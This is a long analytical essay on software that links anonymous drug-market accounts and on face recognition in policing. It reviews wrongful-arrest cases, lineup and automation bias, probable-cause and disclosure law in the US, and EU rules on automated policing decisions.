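VendorLink's two highlighting programs gave opposite results on whether the words in one advertisement counted for or against the vendor. One gave them a total score of −1.61, meaning against, and the other gave a positive total. This matters because an analyst who doesn't trust a number may trust the highlighted words beside it. Saxena and colleagues suspect the conflict arose partly because they computed the highlights from a single summary position in the model instead of from the whole text, but they had not worked out the cause.

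In IDTraffickers, Saxena and colleagues used highlighting to judge whether the telephone labels were right. The classifier relied on different words and grammar for vendors 11178 and 11189, which they took as a sign that the two were separate people. This argument is partly circular, because training pushes the classifier to separate any two labels, even if one person wrote everything under both. They warn that highlighting methods can be manipulated, can miss context and often disagree with one another. Saxena left explanations for MATCHED's combination of text and pictures to future work.

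Asking a language model to give reasons for its answer isn't obviously better. When Zhang and Zhang had GPT-4.1 compare two articles directly, with only a few samples per author, it kept concluding that the styles were significantly different, even when both were formal news reports. It scored 0.500 in that test, and between 0.619 and 0.645 when given measured features such as average sentence length and the number of different words. The reasons it gave without those measurements might have persuaded an officer with no other information.

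LambdaG has an advantage here because its raw score is the sum of a separate contribution from each word or punctuation mark. An examiner can list the contributions, and an opposing expert can add them up. If most of BlueHarbour's score came from one refund paragraph, both would see it.

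## Whether police check leads before they act

Nearly everyone who argues about account links relies on police to corroborate them, but hardly any public record shows whether they do. The record for face recognition is much fuller. Police forces have told officers for years that a match is only a lead, and lawsuits and news reports have shown what some officers did with their matches. Not all of this applies to online accounts, because faces and writing styles can mislead people in different ways.

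### Dillon, Killinger and Williams

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police arrested Robert Dillon for it, though he lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. He is now suing the city, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which begin with a poor photograph.

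An officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition software. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the search showed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The figure measures the two images' similarity on the software's own scale and, like BlueHarbour's 0.80, is not a probability. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant never told O'Connell how many other people the software listed or how they scored.

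O'Connell did follow up the lead. He phoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He asked for records from licence-plate cameras, which had not picked up either of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before the incident to the day after. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had told police that the man was a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure.

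Six months later O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. According to the complaint, he told the judge about the 93 percent and the manager's choice but left out the phone call, the plate search and the remark about a regular customer. That remark is hard to reconcile with Dillon living 300 miles away. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

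If the allegations are true, O'Connell made several checks, and his mistake was to give the judge only the one that agreed with the software. The plate search was weak evidence, since Dillon could have travelled in another car. The man in the restaurant seems to have ordered online or through an app, so McDonald's account or payment details might have named him. That would have been a stronger check, but Dillon's lawyers believe police never asked for those details.

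In September 2023, police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger although he was carrying several identity documents that should have cleared him. Facial recognition software at the Peppermill casino had matched him to a man whom the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger's documents included a driving licence with his photograph, and the name on them was not the banned man's. Officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that police could check his fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Jager suspected that Killinger had obtained the documents through an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. Killinger says he needed treatment for his shoulder after several hours in handcuffs.

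Fingerprints would have been independent corroboration of the face match, but police arrested Killinger in order to take them, so they took him into custody on the match alone. According to Killinger's complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none. Reno police had no policy on face recognition, and Jager said that officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. Killinger's lawyers allege that this led to thousands of unlawful arrests. The casino has settled. The case against the city was still open in October 2026 and centered on how Reno had trained its officers, as Burt (2026) reported in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

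Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a lead can stop being labeled as a lead when people pass it on. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody posing as bank customers withdrew thousands of dollars at branches in three Maryland counties. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. Her lawyers at the ACLU (2026) traced the error in a letter to the Anne Arundel County police chief, using the bank's memos, police reports and court dockets. They were arguing her side, but anyone can check most of their account against those documents.

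The bank's investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told Montgomery County police that the software had "suggested" Williams. Ten days later he wrote to the other two counties that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in the earlier case, without mentioning the software. An Anne Arundel detective copied the sentence into her report, compared some photographs, decided they showed the same woman, and repeated the sentence when she applied for a warrant.

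A Montgomery County detective wrote in an e-mail, copied to the Anne Arundel detective, that the bank's identification needed separate verification. By the letter's dates, the e-mail came twelve days after the Anne Arundel detective drew up the charges, so it could not have changed the application. But the warrant stood for another fourteen months, until guards at a military base in Oklahoma found it in June 2021 during a routine identity check, when Williams was riding along on her daughter's food delivery. She spent six months in jail in two states before prosecutors in all three counties dropped their cases. The police already had records showing past addresses and arrests in Oklahoma and Ohio but none in Maryland.

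### Counting the wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU counted Williams as the fourteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. At least seven of the fourteen arrests followed a lineup that police had built around the match. By July, the ACLU's lawyers in the Dillon case counted fifteen people, more than half of them arrested after lineups. They had added Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville. According to the complaint, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, whose sergeant had run the search in Dillon's case, also relied on a false match in Richardson's.

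The total depends on what counts as an error. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) listed eight wrongful arrests, including that of Jason Vernau, whom the ACLU leaves out. The software had identified Vernau correctly, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. It showed him cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500 on the day somebody else cashed a fraudulent one for $36,000. Both lists omit Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024. Prosecutors dropped a cheque fraud charge against him after he showed he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Adding both men would bring the total to seventeen.

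### Why a lineup repeats the match

In a photo lineup, police put the suspect's picture among several others, usually five, of people they know to be innocent. Police choose these people, called fillers, because they look like the suspect. Suppose detectives suspect a man of a robbery because he tried to sell the victim's phone. If he is innocent, he probably looks no more like the real robber than the fillers do, so a witness who picks him out gives the detectives new information.

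Face recognition removes that protection, because the software chose the man for looking like the robber, while the fillers only look like the man.

A witness's identification is weaker evidence when software found the suspect by resemblance. In an invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time, an innocent suspect whom detectives found through a phone 10 percent of the time, and an innocent lookalike whom software found 50 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for an identification is therefore 6 when detectives found the suspect through a phone and 1.2 when software found the suspect.

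Suspect found through the phone: 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

Suspect found by the software: 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the lineup, the witness's choice raises the probability of guilt to about 86 percent in the phone case but only about 55 percent in the software case. The detective sees the same thing both times, a witness pointing at a photograph. No one has measured the true percentages for software lookalikes in an experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but few people who have looked at the problem dispute its direction. A federal court in Detroit, ruling in a suit by Porcha Woodruff, whom police had arrested, wrote that a false match in a lineup "is likely to cause the false match to be selected". Detroit's police chief had said much the same in 2023. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The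 Washington Post that police may "trick" a witness this way without realising it.

Detectives can add to the problem by influencing a witness. Christopher Gatlin became a suspect in an attack on a security guard near St. Louis after software compared a blurred, half-covered face with a collection of mugshots. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. Eight months after the attack, officers showed him six photographs. He rejected Gatlin's and picked another man. A detective then asked him to think about complexion, hair and hats, and he chose Gatlin. His choice was the only evidence when police filed the complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the case after a judge watched the body-camera video and threw out the identification. The lead detective told Gatlin's lawyer that he did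 not consider the procedure a reliable way to identify a suspect.

An officer who compares the photographs has the same difficulty as the witness. An officer's comparison was the only confirmation in Kimberlee Williams's case. Angela Lipps of Tennessee makes a similar complaint about North Dakota police in a lawsuit described in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

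### Deference to the software

Resemblance explains why an honest witness picks the wrong person, but not why trained people discount contrary evidence. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other information automation bias.

An experiment with fingerprints comes closest to isolating the effect of a ranking on the person checking it. The Washington Post reported that in 2012 a neuroscientist at University College London studied examiners working from a computer's list of possible matches and found that the order of the list affected their decisions. They were more likely to make a false match with a print near the top. Since a print's position on the list doesn't change how similar it is to another print, the error had to come from the examiners' faith in the ranking. The study covered professionals doing their ordinary fingerprint work and did not measure how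 often a detective would make an arrest based on a ranking. But an analyst who opens the list for NorthPier and finds BlueHarbour in first place is in much the same position as those examiners.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is also difficult. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30 percent for professional examiners on simulated face recognition tasks. This figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how far people defer to the software, but the two problems probably compound each other, since people who are unsure have more reason to rely on the software. A Michigan state examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams from hundreds of candidates, and later testified that she had "loved" details such as the thickness of his lips and the way his facial hair grew.

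Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a 2019 robbery after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else, according to documents from his lawsuit. The town settled for $300,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. It is unclear from this case alone whether the arrest resulted from automation bias, haste or carelessness.

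### What reporters found in police records

Lawsuits mostly reveal the cases that went badly wrong. To see what police did more generally, The Washington Post asked 75 departments that used face recognition for records. Forty supplied records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments' records lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most were breaking their own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

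Fifteen of 23 is 65 percent, but that is a share of departments, not of arrests. A department that skipped the check in two of a hundred cases counts the same as one that always skipped it. The 23 were also the departments that kept detailed records and handed them over, and they may have been more careful than the others or just better at paperwork.

Police who make an arrest without corroboration may still have the right person. In Florence, Kentucky, where Osorio is now suing a detective, the reporters found four such arrests. One person had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

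According to the reporters' summary of *Arrested by AI* for the Online Journalism Awards, officers often had "confirmed" the match, but only by looking at the photographs or showing them to a witness. Many of them may have believed that they were following the policy. A rule against relying on a match alone does not stop an officer who counts a second look at the same face as separate evidence.

### "A people problem"

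The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the face recognition database that at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search by 2022. The office was a defendant in the first version of Dillon's lawsuit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), but not in the amended one. In its answer, the office denied that its software had failed and called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It said search results are never "matches", officers must establish probable cause by other means, and its agreement with Jacksonville Beach police required officers to take training before using the system.

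The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if a detective brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". But a sergeant from his office had reported the 93 percent match, allegedly without warning that it was only a lead. The Jacksonville Beach police said only that prosecutors alone decide whether to go ahead with a warrant.

These replies are right that the software did not arrest anyone, but they fit O'Connell's case badly because he also relied on a witness who said she was certain. The department's policy, like Orlando's, required officers to determine for themselves who the suspect was, and Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a lineup met that requirement. If the lawyers are right, more training on the existing rule would not have helped much, because the rule never defined an independent determination.

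Blaming users also presents a practical difficulty. The makers of account-linking software use the same division of labour, in which the tool suggests a link and the investigator verifies it. When the same mistake turns up in Florida, Missouri, Michigan and New Jersey, the people who design this arrangement have to expect it.

### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams limits arrests and also requires a supervisor to confirm that there is other reliable evidence against a person before officers hold a lineup. Indiana has put a similar limit on lineups into state law.

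The most visible effect has been a drop in face recognition searches by Detroit police. They ran 136 in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update. Of the nine in 2025, three were for murders, three for aggravated assaults and two for robberies. All nine used images of Black men. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, welcomed the low numbers and said the technology should be a last resort.

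All three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests came before the settlement, which is encouraging, but there have been too few searches since to show that the new rules prevent errors. Even if one search in every hundred led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a 69 percent chance of none in the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025. Fewer than 37 searches took place after the settlement, because some of the 28 in 2024 came before it.

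Searches may have fallen because officers stopped running ones they could not have used properly, as the reformers wanted. The paperwork and the threat of dismissal may also have deterred officers from searches that would have helped, but nobody has published figures on crimes that went unsolved as a result. Use had already fallen by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023, so the settlement cannot explain the whole decline.

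### Why the known cases give no failure rate

The rate of wrongful arrests per search can't be calculated from the fifteen known cases, because nobody knows the number of searches. Most departments do not have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records. Clearview AI, which sells the software, has told investors that 3,100 departments use its product, without naming most of them. For The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters gathered records of more than 1,000 investigations from departments in 15 states. Dividing the fifteen arrests by those investigations would not give a meaningful rate, because the arrests come from the whole country and the investigations come only from departments that answered the request.

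Fifteen is also an undercount, because many people never learn that software led police to them. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, but the public didn't hear about it until January 2025. Williams's arrest took nearly five years to become public, so more arrests from the past few years may still come to light. Innocent people who plead guilty to avoid a long sentence may never be counted.

The known cases are also the ones in which the mistake was easy to prove. Dillon and Williams lived far from the crimes, Killinger had his licence, and Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller than the suspect. If police wrongly arrested a man of the right height who lived near the robbery and was home alone that night, the mistake would be much less likely to come to light. The small number of known cases therefore does not prove that errors are rare.

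### What carries over to account links

No witness can recognise the author of an advertisement, because nobody saw NorthPier's seller type it. The lineup, which led to about half of the known wrongful arrests, therefore has no direct equivalent. The closest is a linguist who compares only the two accounts that the software has already paired. More often an analyst will make the comparison, and that step failed in Kimberlee Williams's case, when the Anne Arundel detective compared two photographs and wrongly concluded that they showed the same woman. An analyst who compares two refund paragraphs can just as easily conclude wrongly that one person wrote both.

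Warnings can be lost in the same way when software links online accounts. Online markets have customers in many places, so one force's link is likely to become another force's starting point. One careless summary could turn "software suggests that NorthPier and BlueHarbour may be the same seller" into "NorthPier, also known as BlueHarbour", much as Williams's name went through a similar change in ten days.

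Account linking has one advantage. The casino's match led police to a man standing in front of them, whereas the analyst still has to get records from an e-mail provider or an exchange, which takes time and leaves a paper trail.

The extra steps can also make a link look better supported than it is. Suppose the e-mail provider's records lead to the man from Ohio, and agents find BlueHarbour's password on his laptop. This is excellent evidence that he ran BlueHarbour. It does nothing to show that BlueHarbour and NorthPier are the same seller, yet a file with a software link, a subpoena and a seized password looks thoroughly corroborated. O'Connell's file looked corroborated in the same way, but its percentage, lineup and sworn statement all came from one search.

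The man from Ohio would also find it harder to clear himself than Dillon did. Dillon could point out that he lived 300 miles from the restaurant, but a person can post an advertisement from anywhere, at any hour. The man from Ohio could perhaps show that NorthPier was sending out parcels while he was in hospital, if agents had kept a record of the postmarks. Police would have to look for such evidence deliberately, and tell the judge about it if it weakened their case.

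Applied to online markets, Detroit's rule would require evidence that ties the suspect to NorthPier independently of the BlueHarbour account. His fingerprints inside a parcel from an undercover purchase from NorthPier would satisfy it. So would NorthPier's private key on his laptop, but agents would first need grounds to search the laptop.

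## Whether a link can justify a search or an arrest

To search the laptop of the man from Ohio, agents must persuade a judge that they have probable cause. If they have made no undercover purchases, their only evidence may be the software's link between NorthPier and BlueHarbour, plus the name behind BlueHarbour's e-mail address. Few rulings deal with this kind of evidence, but judges have long had to decide how much to trust informants, anonymous letters and drug-detection dogs.

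### How judges treat an imperfect source

In 1978 police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing Lance and Sue Gates of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida and that Lance would fly down and drive it back, loaded with drugs. Police found that Lance had flown to Florida and had set off north by car with a woman the next morning. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the letter alone could not justify a search, but the letter and the journey together could. It told judges to weigh all the circumstances together and abandoned an older test under which a tip had to pass separate checks on the informant's honesty and source of knowledge.

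As with that letter, the judge cannot question the source of a link, but police can check what it implies. If one person runs both NorthPier and BlueHarbour, the two accounts' parcels probably come from the same area, and their bitcoin may reach the same exchange account.

The US Supreme Court considered a source closer to software in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), which concerned a drug-detection dog. Florida's highest court had wanted records of how often the dog was wrong on the street. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a dog's success in controlled tests can be enough if the defendant has a chance to challenge it. In a controlled test, the trainer knows where the drugs are. Nobody has tested VendorLink's suspected aliases this way, because nobody knows who controls the accounts.

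A search requires less proof than a conviction because police search to find proof. In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals ruling, Calabrese (2025) quotes an old Supreme Court formula that probable cause "means less than evidence which would justify condemnation". The judge usually decides on a warrant after hearing only from police, and a reviewing court defers to that decision. Calabrese also lists factors to weigh, including the age of the information and the connection between the crime, the items police want and the place they would search.

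The age of the information matters in the Ohio man's case. BlueHarbour's market closed last year, so any pills he kept at home then may be gone, though records on a laptop last longer. NorthPier is still selling, so police would need the link to show that the crime is continuing, as well as that the two accounts have the same owner.

### The Unabomber's essay and the bitcoin clusters

The best-known warrant based partly on a comparison of writings involved no machine learning. In 1995 The Washington Post published a long essay by the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people since 1978. David Kaczynski thought it sounded like his brother Theodore, and the family gave the FBI letters and an essay from 1971. Terry Turchie, an FBI inspector, described the similarities in an affidavit. He also showed that bombs had been found in or sent from places where Theodore had lived or worked. A federal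 judge in Montana approved a search of Theodore's cabin in April 1996, and agents found a live bomb, bomb parts and journals. In 1997 the trial judge refused to suppress the evidence. Theodore pleaded guilty the next year, and no court has overturned the search.

The warrant is a precedent for using writing style as one reason among several, but in most respects the police had stronger grounds than an account link would give them. The agents were comparing an anonymous essay with a named man's known writing, at the suggestion of someone who had read that writing for years. Turchie also told the judge that other people had analysed the manifesto and attributed it to a different suspect, so the judge could weigh the disagreement, and approved the search anyway.

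In 2022 Zia Faruqui, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Washington, DC, found in a written opinion that blockchain clustering software was reliable enough to support probable cause. Agents investigating money laundering had relied partly on its output when they applied to search several e-mail accounts. There is no sign that a higher court has reviewed the opinion, and a judge in the same court later let jurors hear clustering evidence in the trial of Roman Sterlingov. But a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and nobody argued against this application, because police apply for warrants without the suspect present.

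Faruqui's reasoning does not extend easily to writing style. Investigators have often been able to check bitcoin clusters against exchange records, but they have no comparable records for checking VendorLink's scores.

### *State v. Tolbert*

On 14 February 2024, cameras in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man in a dark Adidas outfit shooting another man, who later died. Six days later, detectives watching a live street camera saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go to a nearby shop. They sent pictures from the shop to a regional police intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI's face recognition software. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), the search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole.

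Detective Michael Legg applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's apartment. He wrote that police had "received an identification" through the centre, but did not mention face recognition, the photographs of other people, or the warning on the centre's report that officers should treat the results as investigative leads. A judge signed the warrant that day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit, and a grand jury indicted Tolbert on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

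The software did less than Legg's wording implied. Clearview compared Tolbert's face with the shopper's, so even a perfect match would have shown only that Tolbert went to the shop. Detectives had concluded that the shopper was the killer from his clothes, build and walk. Similarly, an account link doesn't by itself connect BlueHarbour's owner to NorthPier.

In January 2025, the trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and suppressed everything from the search. The state appealed, and Calabrese and two colleagues reversed the ruling that September. They sent the case back without upholding the warrant, because the trial judge had not decided whether Legg's statements were deliberately false or reckless, or whether the rest of the affidavit was enough to support the warrant without them.

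On 6 January 2026, the trial judge made those findings against the police and suppressed the evidence again. The state appealed three days later, and the appeal was still undecided in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

Prosecutors say that Legg did not need the match, because officers had seen the suspect use a front door that leads only to Tolbert's apartment. The ACLU's *State of Ohio v. Qeyeon Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting Tolbert, points out that Legg left this fact out of the affidavit too. Without it, the judge had only the match to connect the man on camera with one apartment in a three-storey building. Legg may have had grounds for a search but failed to write them down. If the ruling survives, it will therefore be a better precedent on misleading affidavits than on whether a face match can support a warrant when police describe the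 match honestly.

### When the affidavit misleads the judge

The rule on misleading affidavits comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). A defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then deletes the statement and asks whether the rest amounts to probable cause. For an omission, it adds the missing facts and asks the same question. Because carelessness is not enough, an officer who copied "NorthPier, also known as BlueHarbour" from another force's summary, without knowing that software had suggested the link, might be able to defend the sentence.

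An officer's recklessness can also keep evidence out of court. Under *United States v. Leon* (1984), prosecutors can usually use what police found with a defective warrant if the officers reasonably believed it was valid, but generally not if the officer who applied for the warrant lied or was reckless.

Ohio has a further rule about guesses that officers present as facts. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), police got a warrant for a suspect's computer after a detective wrote that he had searched for an address online, although the suspect had mentioned only court records. Ohio's Supreme Court overturned the lower courts and ruled that the evidence from the computer should have been suppressed. Under this rule, a hidden inference is more serious the more directly it bears on probable cause and the more complicated the reasoning behind it. An account link would be serious on both counts, since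 the judge would need to know about the training data, the ranking and the cut-off to test it.

The *Franks* rule also covers omitted facts that favour the suspect. In *Porcha Woodruff v. LaShauntia Oliver* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for the detective who had obtained the warrant for Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for a carjacking. An examiner had picked Woodruff from 73 candidates the software returned, and the victim then chose an eight-year-old mugshot of her from a lineup. Police records mentioned a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the detective had seen none on the suspect in the video. Levy thought leaving this out might have been negligent, but she found it neither reckless nor important enough to defeat probable cause. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, but the detective did not know this and so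 could not have hidden it.

Woodruff argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy found no duty to investigate further when an officer knows of no evidence of innocence, which gives little protection to people whom software has picked out. A detective who makes several checks, as Scott O'Connell did before Robert Dillon's arrest, can be sued for leaving out the results, a risk that a detective who makes no checks avoids. Levy also did not decide whether the face match had tainted the lineup, an argument that the ACLU had raised but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt.

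In an honest affidavit about NorthPier, agents would say that software compared it with 4,000 accounts and ranked BlueHarbour first, with a score of 0.80, and GreyGull second, with 0.76. They would add that these scores are not probabilities and that nobody has measured how often such links are wrong. Under *Franks*, agents who have a laboratory report, postal records and an exchange account could leave the link out, because adding it would not weaken their case.

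Disclosure helps only if the judge understands what the software can do. Wessler describes an Indiana detective who told a judge he had used Clearview's software to "positively identify" a suspect and got an arrest warrant without offering any other confirmation.

### Arrests on a match alone

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judge considered only Osorio's allegations, and a trial may show that the detective had other evidence.

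The rule would still let police use a match alongside stronger evidence. The ACLU attached a 2024 order from a Minnesota burglary case, *State v. Archambault*, to its Tolbert brief. Judge Andrew Gordon excluded the face recognition evidence because the software, and the way the analyst had used it, did not reliably produce accurate results. But he let the prosecution continue because an independent tip naming Gerald Archambault was enough for probable cause.

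Several US states have written similar limits into law. In Washington, police may not use a face recognition match as the sole basis for probable cause. Under a 2021 Maine law, a match does not justify an arrest, search or seizure without other evidence. Maryland's law, in effect since 2024, requires additional evidence that police have obtained independently. Virginia goes further by barring police from using a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, though a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. According to the ACLU's *Robert Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), Indiana, like Detroit, bans arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup.

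The Indiana and Detroit rules deal best with the known wrongful arrests, since about half of those arrests followed a lineup. Under a "sole basis" rule, an officer could argue that the witness's choice in the lineup was enough additional evidence. Even under Maryland's wording, a court would have to decide whether an officer who looks at the same two photographs has independently obtained any evidence.

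These laws all cover only face recognition. A police force in Maryland or Maine that linked two vendors by their writing would have to meet the ordinary test for probable cause, but not the requirements of the state's face recognition law. To cover account links, a state would have to define the technology more broadly, for instance as any software that suggests who an unknown person is.

### The European rules

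Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whatever technique the police use. It would cover an arrest, but probably not an analyst's decision to read BlueHarbour's old advertisements.

Most disputes would be about the word "solely". An investigator who reads the advertisements and agrees with the software can say that a human made the decision. The EU's highest court interpreted a similar rule more strictly in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case on credit scores, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That case arose under the EU's general data protection law rather than the police directive. If judges applied the same reasoning to the directive, an arrest that followed almost automatically from a link could break the rule even though an officer had signed the papers.

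Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already connect that person to it. Account linking concerns who wrote existing advertisements, so it would normally fall outside the ban.

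Police in the EU who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect's face will need approval from a court or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They will not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. In all cases, they will be barred from basing a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the result. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties, along with most others for high-risk systems of this type, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

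The face-search rules cover biometric systems generally, and the Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics. Its examples include gait and typing rhythm. A lawyer could argue that writing style also qualifies. The argument is weak for VendorLink, because a biometric search is supposed to identify a person and VendorLink only connects accounts.

The Act's category of high-risk police profiling fits better. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour or interests. A tool that groups a seller's advertisements and infers the seller's habits might well qualify. From December 2027, police would then have to keep the tool's logs and assign trained people to oversee it, but they would not need a judge's approval to run a search.

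### A strong link and one weak fact

A prosecutor could accept all of this and still argue that a strong link plus one weak fact should be enough for a warrant. *Gates* seems to support the argument, since an anonymous letter and a legal trip to Florida were enough there. Each item can be weak on its own because judges consider them together.

The argument depends on which weak fact the police have. Take the earlier invented example, in which a police unit compared two markets and only 4.4 percent of the software's links were true. Suppose one of those links connects NorthPier and BlueHarbour, and NorthPier's parcels carry Ohio postmarks. About 3.5 percent of Americans live in Ohio. If the man from Ohio would always post from his own state, and other sellers are spread like the population, the postmark has a likelihood ratio of about 1 / 0.035, or 29. Multiplying the odds gives

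0.046 × 29 ≈ 1.3, or a probability of about 57 percent.

That would probably satisfy a judge, since the Supreme Court's "fair probability" standard does not require the police to be more likely right than wrong.

Now suppose the weak fact is an old drug conviction. The conviction makes it more likely that the man ran BlueHarbour, which the e-mail records already suggest. But it has almost no bearing on whether BlueHarbour and NorthPier are the same seller, so the link remains at about 4.4 percent. In Tolbert's case, the trial judge similarly called the mention of parole "a little poison" because it made the suspect look worse without helping to show that he was the killer.

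The link would be far stronger if other evidence had narrowed NorthPier's possible earlier accounts to ten before the software ran, but the score could still be 0.80. A judge who doesn't know how many accounts the software searched cannot tell the two cases apart.

Nobody has measured how strong a link is for real drug advertisements, so a prosecutor who calls one strong is assuming what most needs proof. With current tools, a judge would have good reason to give the link little weight and ask whether the other facts nearly amount to probable cause on their own.

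If they do, the least intrusive useful step is a warrant for BlueHarbour's mailbox, the kind of search Faruqui approved. Messages about NorthPier's orders would confirm the link and could support a search of the man's house. An arrest can wait until agents have looked for NorthPier's private key on his laptop, unless he is likely to flee or destroy evidence.

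## Whether the accused must be told that software supplied the lead

Suppose agents searched the laptop of the man from Ohio, found BlueHarbour's password and charged him with both accounts' sales. His lawyer receives the laptop report, the e-mail provider's records and photographs of parcels. None of these explains why agents took an interest in an account on a market that closed last year. A lawyer who doesn't know that software linked the accounts can't ask how many accounts it searched, or who runs GreyGull.

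### What prosecutors have to hand over

Disclosure is the prosecution's duty to give the defence relevant material, including anything that helps the accused. In the United States the duty rests partly on the Constitution. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors had withheld a statement in which John Brady's accomplice admitted the killing. The Supreme Court held that due process obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Later rulings extended the duty to evidence that discredits a prosecution witness, and made prosecutors responsible for finding out what the police know. Evidence is material only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The prosecutor is the first to judge this, before trial.

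Rules of procedure go further. Under Rule 16 of the federal criminal rules, the defence may inspect items in the government's possession that are material to preparing its case. Federal courts in the western states treat an item as material if it would help a possible defence, but the defendant must show this with facts, not guesses. New Jersey requires only that the material be relevant. A link could therefore be disclosed in a New Jersey state court but not in a nearby federal court.

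Most defendants plead guilty, so the timing of disclosure also matters. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a plea, evidence that merely undermines a witness. A ranked list that pointed to a different seller might count as evidence of innocence, and appeal courts disagree about whether prosecutors must disclose such evidence before a plea.

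Prosecutors argue that a lead falls outside these duties if no jury hears about it. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case, they called face recognition an "investigatory tool" that they would not use at trial, and said an informant's information would have led police to Miles anyway. The argument has some force, because a jury decides on the evidence it hears, and a good witness is no less reliable if police found them through a bad tip.

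Defence lawyers answer that the software's list of candidates may itself be evidence. EFF, a digital rights group, and the ACLU told Florida's Supreme Court that if a human witness had said other people in a lineup also looked like the criminal, the state would have had to disclose it. They want the same rule to apply when software returns several candidates.

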